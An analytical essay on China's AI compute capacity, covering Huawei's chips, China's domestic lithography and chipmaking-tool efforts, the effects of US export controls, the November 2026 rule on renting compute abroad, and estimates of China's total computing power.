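Linking chips cannot give them more total computing power than they already have. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview, McGuire recalls that American officials assumed in their estimates that Huawei could link its chips without loss. They still expected Huawei to fall far behind because it could not make enough chips. A full SuperPoD of 8,192 chips comes to about 4,100 H100e, and the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

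Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards, made up of many SuperPoDs, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). If all the cards are 950s, the cluster has about 129,000 H100e. That is enough for a serious training run, but it uses about 15 per cent of Huawei's output for the year.

### What better software could add

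Programmers program the Ascend chips using CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN dates from 2018 but is still hard to use. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

Huawei has since tried to make its chips easier to use. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, so that customers could fix problems themselves. Huawei also used some of the 950's limited silicon to support the way CUDA programs divide up their work. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so they have good reason to help. Epoch AI thinks their work could start a cycle in which better software attracts more users, who find more faults, though it says this has barely begun.

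Better software would let each Huawei 910C do roughly a quarter more work if it raised the chip's real performance from about 60 per cent of an H100's to the 76 per cent it has on paper. The gains can be larger when running finished models, but Nvidia's customers can use such improvements too, and it would take many of them to close a 25-fold gap in total output.

### Folding the logic

Huawei's long-term plan for getting past SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. SMIC's transistors would stay the same size, but twice as many could fit in the same area of the package. Some signals would also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die, which would save time and power.

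Solder is too coarse for connecting the layers, so the factory joins tiny copper pads directly, a technique called hybrid bonding. China is fairly well placed to use it because its packaging companies have decades of experience, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and American rules leave most of the bonding machines uncontrolled. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

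Huawei is starting with phones. For its 2026 Kirin chip it reports 54 per cent more transistors per unit of area and either 41 per cent less power or a 13 per cent higher clock speed. Huawei measured the power and speed gains at different voltages, so a user can't have both at once.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip because it is larger and hotter. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Kirin phone dies work, so a stack of two would work about half the time. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and little more than 1 per cent of stacks made from them. About 12 per cent of stacks made from the 950's smaller dies would work. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it then has to place each die separately with great precision. Heat is harder to avoid, because an AI chip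 draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip only about 10.

Huawei does not plan to use folding in its AI chips until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, on a process with twice the density of SMIC's, so folding may keep Huawei from falling further behind but not let it catch up. Folding would also do little to ease a shortage of memory, because a chip with twice the logic still needs HBM. Huawei hopes eventually to put memory directly on top of the logic, where it could connect across the whole surface instead of only at the edges.

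### A larger share of a market short of chips

Chinese companies are buying more Chinese chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a June forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Domestic chip suppliers would have 56 per cent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23 per cent. By August, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

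The figures for 2025 do not agree well. A count in the same Tom's Hardware article puts the total at 4 million chips, of which 2.2 million (55 per cent) were Nvidia's, 812,000 Huawei's and 160,000 AMD's. By that count, foreign chips had 59 per cent of the market, not 34. The two figures may cover different products. The Huawei number, though, is close to the other estimates of about 800,000.

A high market share is a poor measure of how much computing power China has. By that count, Chinese companies supplied about 1.6 million chips in 2025. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by 83 per cent in 2026, which would bring the total to about 3 million. If those were 90 per cent of the market, China would buy 3.3 million chips, fewer than the year before. These figures may not cover the same chips, but the calculation shows how Huawei's share could grow while its customers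 got fewer chips.

The shortage also helps weaker suppliers. Iluvatar CoreX, which had little more than 1 per cent of the market in 2025, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and diverted some it had meant to use itself, according to Reuters. Such sales give Chinese designers money and experienced users, which will help later generations of their chips. But the designers compete for the same HBM, so in the short run more chips for one company may mean fewer for another.

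### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which China's memory makers do very well. By the end of 2030 they would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output.

That would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown further by 2030. But it would be between half and four fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026. Export controls could still be keeping China far behind, but they would be close to failing if the aim were to keep it below the computing power of today's leaders.

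The calculation depends on several favorable assumptions. Other estimates put China's DRAM capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the result to between 8 and 13 million H100e. The memory makers would also have to devote nearly a third of their wafers to HBM, even though they have just had a record year selling ordinary memory.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and that this chip has 384 gigabytes of memory and eight times the arithmetic performance of a 950. Huawei has not published the 980's memory specifications. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors in the same area, so without a much better design each 980 would need nearly seven times as much logic silicon as a 950, or about 13 dies of 400 square millimetres. Twelve to 18 million H100e would take 3 to 4.5 million 980s. At 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC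 would have to process 65,000 to 100,000 wafers a month to make them, before any losses in packaging. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's entire advanced capacity, including phone chips, to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027.

Even if China solves its memory problem, it could run short of logic dies by 2030. Memory and logic factories both need many more machines for etching, deposition and inspection. The United States already restricts some of these machines, including those that fill the vertical connections in a memory stack with copper. How much China can expand depends on whether it can keep importing such machines or build its own.

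## 2025 to 2026: China's attempt to build its own chipmaking machines

China already builds some of the machines a chip factory needs, but it imports nearly all of its advanced lithography scanners. It cannot import EUV machines, so it is trying to make its own. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen was generating EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

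### From tin droplets to a pattern on a wafer

An EUV machine makes light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, and the plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Even the best of these mirrors absorb about 30 per cent of the light, so after ten reflections 2.8 per cent (0.7¹⁰) is left. If a less experienced manufacturer's mirrors reflected only 60 per cent, 0.6 per cent would be left, and the machine would need a light source nearly five times as powerful.

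The mirrors also need an almost perfect shape. A bump of height h changes the length of the light's path by 2h, because the light travels to the surface and back. A common rule in optics allows a total error of about a fourteenth of the wavelength. If six mirrors project the image and their errors are independent, the surface of each may be off by only

13.5 / (14 × 2 × √6) = 0.2 nanometres,

which is about the width of an atom. Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, takes months to produce such mirrors.

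An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine moves the wafer at high speed and must align each new layer with the layers below to within a few nanometres. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) points out that thousands of processes in the machine depend on one another. A small error in temperature, vibration or timing can ruin the result.

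Officials in Hangzhou have announced a Chinese machine that uses a beam of electrons to draw lines 8 nanometres wide, finer than a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure. But it draws the pattern point by point, which is slow. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* describes it as useful for research and for making masks, but far too slow for making AI chips in volume.

### The machine in Shenzhen

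Reuters' account of the prototype relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. A team that included former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025. They first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. They then made theirs many times larger to get more power, and it now fills nearly a whole factory floor.

Many of the engineers were born in China and had recently retired from ASML. The project gave them identity cards with false names. Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on the project. Some parts come from older ASML machines or the second-hand market, and intermediary companies sometimes hide who is buying. The prototype also contains restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' sources. Canon said it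 was not aware of this. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus.

The optics are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A research institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the system still needs a lot of refinement.

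China's government wants working chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and says the first commercial chips followed in 2019. At that pace, a prototype from 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043.

China should be faster than ASML, which had to find out whether the method would work. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was feasible and "it's just a question of timeline." But the 2028 target is only for a working chip, while ASML's 2019 date is for commercial production, which requires a machine that prints good chips all day at a reasonable cost.

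Copying parts will not be enough for the team to build a working machine. Gilli and colleagues argue that engineers can learn from a foreign machine how its components work and, to some extent, how its designers fitted them together, but that studying it does not give them experience in making the whole system work or a network of suppliers who can meet its tolerances. The former ASML staff supply part of that experience, which makes them more valuable to China than the salvaged parts. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these former employees.

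In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's executives that Washington believed a complete EUV machine could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). American officials gave no evidence in public. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one, and that nobody could move such a large machine unnoticed or run it without ASML's constant servicing. The Shenzhen team's crude prototype suggests that the team had no complete modern machine to copy when it started, but doesn't rule out that one reached China later.

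### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex publicly showed a prototype EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese. Langdao's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Staff at the exhibition thought mass production was three to five years away.

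ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100, according to Tom's Hardware. A rough calculation shows what the difference means for a factory. Suppose a wafer needs 21 joules of light, 1 per cent of the source's output reaches it, and the machine spends 12 seconds loading and aligning it. Then

seconds per wafer = 21 / (0.01 × power in watts) + 12.

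| Light source | EUV power | Exposure time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 600 W | 3.5 seconds | 230 |
| Harbin | 100 W | 21 seconds | 110 |
| Langdao | 15 W | 140 seconds | 24 |

The Chinese figures come from light sources that are not built into production scanners, so the table favors them. Even so, a machine that processed 24 wafers an hour would be useful to a government that values independence over cost. If a chip needed ten EUV layers, one such machine running nonstop could support about 1,700 wafers a month.

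Keeping the source running is harder. A hundred hours is about four days, while a chip factory runs around the clock. Tin from the source can also settle on the mirrors and dim the light. For Koch, meaningful progress would mean a source that has enough power and runs reliably without causing too much contamination.

More power also requires a much stronger laser. If Langdao's source kept its ratio of 15 watts of EUV light to 1,000 watts of laser light, 600 watts would take a 40-kilowatt laser. Another Chinese team, led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, is working on efficiency. It converts 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the minimum for commercial use at about 5.5 per cent.

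*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be announcing prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless. He says China earlier announced a DUV machine that, as far as he knows, no factory has used for mass production.

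This scepticism and the insiders' date of 2030 could both be right, because the prototype could print a working chip in 2030 and still be years from being a machine that SMIC would want to buy. Langdao's announcement does little to settle the question, because it concerns only the light source, while the optics are the weaker part of the Shenzhen machine.

### Five scanners a year

Chinese immersion DUV scanners are much closer to use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and compared it to an ASML model from 2008. The state has since combined Yuliangsheng's engineers with a team from SMEE, the older state-backed scanner maker, in a new company, Shanghai Aishengna, with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital.

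Aishengna planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML typically ships about 130 immersion scanners a year, but its market value fell by roughly $44 billion when the plan became known in July. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. The machines are for testing at SMIC, Hua Hong (another Chinese contract chipmaker) and CXMT.

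Even 25 scanners could support substantial production of advanced chips. An ASML scanner running at half its advertised speed can support 1,980 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, so 25 equally good machines could support 49,500, more than Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. At a third of that speed, they could still support 16,500.

Aishengna has not published its machines' speed or their alignment accuracy, which multipatterning depends on, so it is unknown whether they are good enough. Many of their critical parts come from Japan, so new Japanese export controls could stop production.

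SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It announced a 28-nanometre immersion scanner in 2023, but no factory has put it to use. The most advanced scanner it ships is for 90-nanometre chips. Even among the simplest scanners, which print older chips, it has only 4 per cent of the world market, according to CSIS.

@lithos_graphein thinks predictions of a competitive Chinese immersion scanner by 2030 are wrong. He argues that Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's, but advanced factories still don't buy them. However, Nikon never had a government that could order those factories to buy its machines. Beijing now requires at least half of the equipment for new factory capacity to be Chinese.

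A factory can meet this rule without buying any of the new scanners, though Tom's Hardware expects the rule to guarantee customers for them. If scanners make up a quarter of a factory's equipment budget and it imports them all, two thirds of its remaining equipment spending has to go to Chinese tools. That would put more pressure on foreign makers of other tools than on ASML.

### Where Chinese tools already sell

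Those other toolmakers are doing much better. China's chip industry association says Chinese suppliers provided 35 per cent of the equipment that the country's factories bought in 2025. The government's target was 30 per cent, and three years earlier the share had been about 10 per cent.

| Type of equipment | Chinese suppliers' share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | More than 40% |
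| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and for packaging |
| All equipment | 35% |

The association's total may be too high. In 2024 the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales to China, including services, equalled 77 per cent of the country's equipment spending. That leaves 23 per cent for all other suppliers, Chinese and foreign, or somewhat more if the spending figure excludes services. Either Chinese toolmakers gained a lot of market share in 2025 or the association overcounts.

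Some Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 6 billion yuan in 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker that year, ahead of the American company KLA. SiCarrier, which is linked to Huawei, showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025. It reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan of orders by September.

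Etching and deposition are useful strengths for a country without EUV, because multipatterning replaces exposures with extra rounds of both. But at a 40 per cent share, more than half of these purchases still go to foreign suppliers. The figures also do not separate tools for 7-nanometre chips from tools for ordinary ones. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies, including Naura, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

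### What China had started before the controls

Lithography has been a priority for China since its 2006 medium- and long-term science plan, according to CSIS. In 2014 the government issued a national plan for the chip industry, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and set up the national chip fund. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of 70 per cent domestic supply for core components by 2025. American critics of the US export controls often argue that they pushed China into building its own industry. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, calls this a myth, noting that Beijing has put billions into chips since 2014.

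The controls therefore did not create China's ambition, but they may have increased its funding. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the later two rounds had only matched the first, the fund would have raised about 270 billion yuan less, or two fifths of its 687 billion total. Some of that increase would probably have happened without the controls, because China's chip industry and economy were growing. But the government is now steering the money raised in 2024 towards lithography and chip-design software, two of the areas where foreign suppliers have cut China off or threatened to.

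The timing of the EUV effort also suggests that the controls prompted it. China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, the year SMIC's EUV machine failed to arrive and BIS added Huawei to its Entity List. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

### What changed when factories could no longer rely on imports

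The controls probably had their largest effect on which tools Chinese factories were willing to use. A chipmaker that tries a new tool risks ruining wafers, so it has little reason to choose a Chinese machine while it can buy a proven American one. An essay in American Affairs argues that, without the controls, Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. A toolmaker needs factories to use its machines in order to find out what is wrong with them.

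Sales support this argument. The share of Chinese equipment rose from about 10 to 35 per cent in the three years after the October 2022 rule, while the previous eight years of state funding had achieved much less. Chinese suppliers also gained more where the rule restricted imports. They now have more than 40 per cent of the market for deposition machines, many of which the rule made subject to licences, whereas China still makes very few immersion scanners, which remained available from abroad. Part of the difference is that scanners are harder to build. The government also set targets for Chinese equipment, though it might have set them lower if imports had been secure.

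CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a drive that was already under way. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) reports on a study that goes further, finding that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. That is plausible for toolmakers such as Naura but much less so for chipmakers. Reuters' sources inside the EUV project, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' success, said the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

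Trade statistics are poor evidence of whether export controls slowed China's chipmaking. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission study in which China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. He concludes that the bans did not slow China down and only shifted American companies' profits to other countries. But most of that period came before the October 2022 rule, and China can gain share through ordinary chips, which the rule did not restrict, without any progress in advanced ones. The figures also can't show how fast China would have grown without controls.

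*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that selling Beijing more American technology would not make it give up on self-sufficiency, because it wants both American technology and its own. The history of scanners partly supports this. Beijing kept funding domestic scanners while Chinese factories bought hundreds from ASML, but that funding produced little that the factories wanted to use. Supplying China seems to have considerably affected what its chipmakers bought while doing little to change the government's plans.

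ASML uses a similar argument against the MATCH Act, the bill that would ban sales of immersion scanners to China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese competitors (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a financial interest in opposing the bill, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China. Dassen is probably right that the ban would help Chinese competitors, because it would give Aishengna customers who have no alternative. But even with that help, a Chinese scanner may not arrive until years after the ban has started to hurt Chinese chipmakers.

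How long a ban delays China depends on the machine. SMIC would probably have had its first EUV machine by 2019 or 2020 if the Dutch had renewed ASML's licence. Even if the refusal alone prompted the Shenzhen project, and the prototype makes its first working chips in 2030, China will have gone without EUV for at least ten years. In etching and deposition, Chinese suppliers took a large part of the market within three years, so the delay was much shorter, and American toolmakers lost customers they may not get back. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that such losses leave American companies with less money to develop the next generation of technology. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and wants the United States to combine targeted restrictions with sustained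 investment in its own innovation.

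## November 2026: rented computing power and the total China can use

A Chinese AI company can use Nvidia's newest chips by renting them in another country and sending its work there over the internet, without smuggling anything or waiting for Chinese scanners. Renting this way was legal on almost any scale until November 2026, and rented chips may supply Chinese companies with more computing power than any other single source.

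### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Export controls apply to goods, software and know-how that leave a country, but rented chips stay where they are. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over the internet, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

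Buying the same chips was much harder. Since 17 November 2023, any company with its headquarters or parent company in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at a site abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Malaysian firm could fill a data centre with Nvidia chips and rent them all to ByteDance, but a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy even one.

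Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) thinks that they probably do, but that they prefer to rent in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

BIS could have restricted renting abroad earlier by attaching conditions to its chip export licences. Tan suggests that Washington may have left the route open on purpose. Renting brought American cloud companies revenue, may have let the government see what Chinese developers were doing, and left it with a threat it could use later, though only once. But a company that can rent Blackwells has less need to buy H200s, so renting also weakened Washington's position in bargaining over chip licences.

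The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would treat renting computing power as an export, including from data centres in the United States. The first version stalled in the Senate, and the second had not become law when BIS acted on its own.

### How much they rent

Some contracts are public. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Those chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, or 45,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

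The total is much harder to establish. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted the chips sold to China and to companies without a cloud business, which left 16 million. King then subtracted about 5 million that the leading American AI developers were using, and reduced the remainder to 9 million after examining the smaller buyers more closely. That is all the computing power cloud companies had available to rent to anyone, so it is a ceiling, not an estimate of China's use. The lower figure is the sum of the arrangements that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true total is probably near it.

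In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria estimated 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He assigned a plausible range to each known project, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered renting. King and Zakaria both depend on public reports, so their close figures are not surprising. The cloud companies could settle much of the question, but when Zakaria asked the four biggest American ones what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would tell him.

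Chinese companies can probably use this computing power for large training runs, although Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Light in an optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Johor and back, but during a training run the chips exchange results with one another, not with Shanghai. The delay would matter only if a company split one run between distant sites. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. A more likely obstacle, suggested by a commenter on Zakaria's article, is that Chinese law limits the export of user data.

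### The limit of 758 H100s

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule is an interim final rule. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this form is often kept for emergencies because it lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards.

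The main provision requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals 758 H100s, or 333 B200s in 42 servers. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 45 times that threshold.

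A company could still do serious work below the limit. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino's companion to Zakaria's article, starts from DeepSeek's report that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so 758 H100s could repeat that run in about 3,700 hours, or five months. They could not train a much larger model in a reasonable time.

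The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, sharing work and copying data among themselves. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions".

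According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to many sales to China, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees.

The second provision requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with an American parent if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

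### Finding out who the customer is

Tan had pointed out in May that a Chinese company could get around such a rule by renting through an anonymous shell company, disguising its location, or dividing its work among several data centres. Because the threshold applies to each unconnected site separately, a company could rent 700 H100s at each of twenty data centres and have 14,000 without anyone needing a licence. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But it could easily run a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different site. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training more than everyday use.

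The exemption for recommender systems is another weakness. ByteDance needs enormous computing power to recommend videos to its users, and many of the chips it uses for this can also train language models. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to. An operator that did not monitor ByteDance would have to rely on the company's own account of what it was running.

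Chinese companies might also rent more computing power in the United States. The rule restricts exports to overseas data centres, and BIS has little power over chips that never leave the country. Tan warned that blocking only overseas rentals would push Chinese customers towards American data centres. That might suit the US government, which could watch them more closely there, but the shift would not reduce their computing power.

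BIS has some advantages with data centre operators that it lacks against smugglers. A large data centre can't be secretly moved to China, and an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has good reason to comply. The incentive is weaker for operators that already have their chips and a Chinese tenant. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia is reserved for Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years, longer than a leading chip usually stays useful for frontier training. Some operators may also go to court, since the law firm Morrison Foerster calls several of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

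It is also unclear how firmly the administration will apply the rule. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it with a licensing staff that was already too small. When asked about the tension between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed, President Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump said he understood both sides.

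The day after BIS announced the rule, China condemned it and promised "necessary measures" (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, 2026). China responded similarly in October 2025, when its rare-earth controls led Washington to suspend a new rule within weeks.

### Adding up the total

Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power range from 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different things. Zakaria's estimate is the most complete, and the table shows his figures for about the end of 2025.

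| Source of computing power | H100e | Range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| **All chips in China** | **1,816,000** | | **64%** |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2,842,000** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **100%** |

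More than four fifths of the legally bought computing power came from chips that Nvidia or AMD had adapted to American rules. The A800 and H800 accounted for about 155,000 H100e, and the H20 for 224,000.

Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller companies supplied the rest. This row is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce, because Huawei may have built all of its chips counted here from TSMC's dies. If it did, at least 90 per cent of the computing power in the table came from factories outside China.

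The other published figures fit this sum once their coverage is clear.

| Estimate | Bought legally | From Chinese designers | Smuggled | Rented | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: just over 5% of the world's compute | Yes | Huawei only | No | No | About 1 million |
| Epoch AI: about 10% of compute since 2022 | Yes | Yes | Probably in part | No | About 2 million |
| Epoch AI: 660,000 smuggled H100e are a third of the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | About 2 million |
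| Zakaria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.8 million |

The 5 per cent comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which measures what Chinese companies officially own. Zakaria counts 1.16 million H100e in the same categories, or 5.8 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide.

The 10 per cent figure comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production, so it probably includes some smuggled chips that were declared on arrival in China. If we use Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling instead of Zakaria's, China has 2.02 million H100e. That is 10 per cent of the world's total, and the 660,000 H100e smuggled are 33 per cent of China's total, so both percentages match Epoch AI's figures.

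Also replacing Zakaria's estimate of rented computing power with King's 670,000 gives a total of 2.69 million. The total hardly changes because one estimate is higher and the other lower, but either could still be badly wrong.

### Counting work instead of chips

Corvino approached the question from the other side, by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services need. He and Zakaria did not compare figures until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. His calculation has four steps:

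1. Running finished models for chatbots, businesses, video generation, surveillance and other uses keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips installed for this purpose work only about 55 per cent of the time, so it takes 431,000.
3. Training uses about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each chip in the training clusters is busy for 2,336 hours a year, that takes another 128,000.
4. Together these make 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment, and 558,000 / 0.2 is 2.8 million.

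The agreement is weak support for Zakaria's total. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible in the last step, which gives between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests and training clusters standing empty between runs. On average, 237,000 H100e are in use for finished models and 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's result.

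Another commenter on Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is somewhat less than Zakaria and Epoch AI think is in China.

A reasonable estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore 1.8 to 2 million H100e in China and roughly another million abroad. China's share of the world's computing power has probably fallen since then, because Huawei's output in 2026 is much smaller than Nvidia's.

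### Fourteen to one

Since 2022 the United States has received roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, or about five times as much if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count as China's. The distribution of China's computing power also matters, because a company training a frontier model needs many chips in one place.

The gap between single sites can be much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. On paper, Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's capacity. The multiple is nearer 18 if Horinger's Ascend chips fall as far short of their specifications as DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C did.

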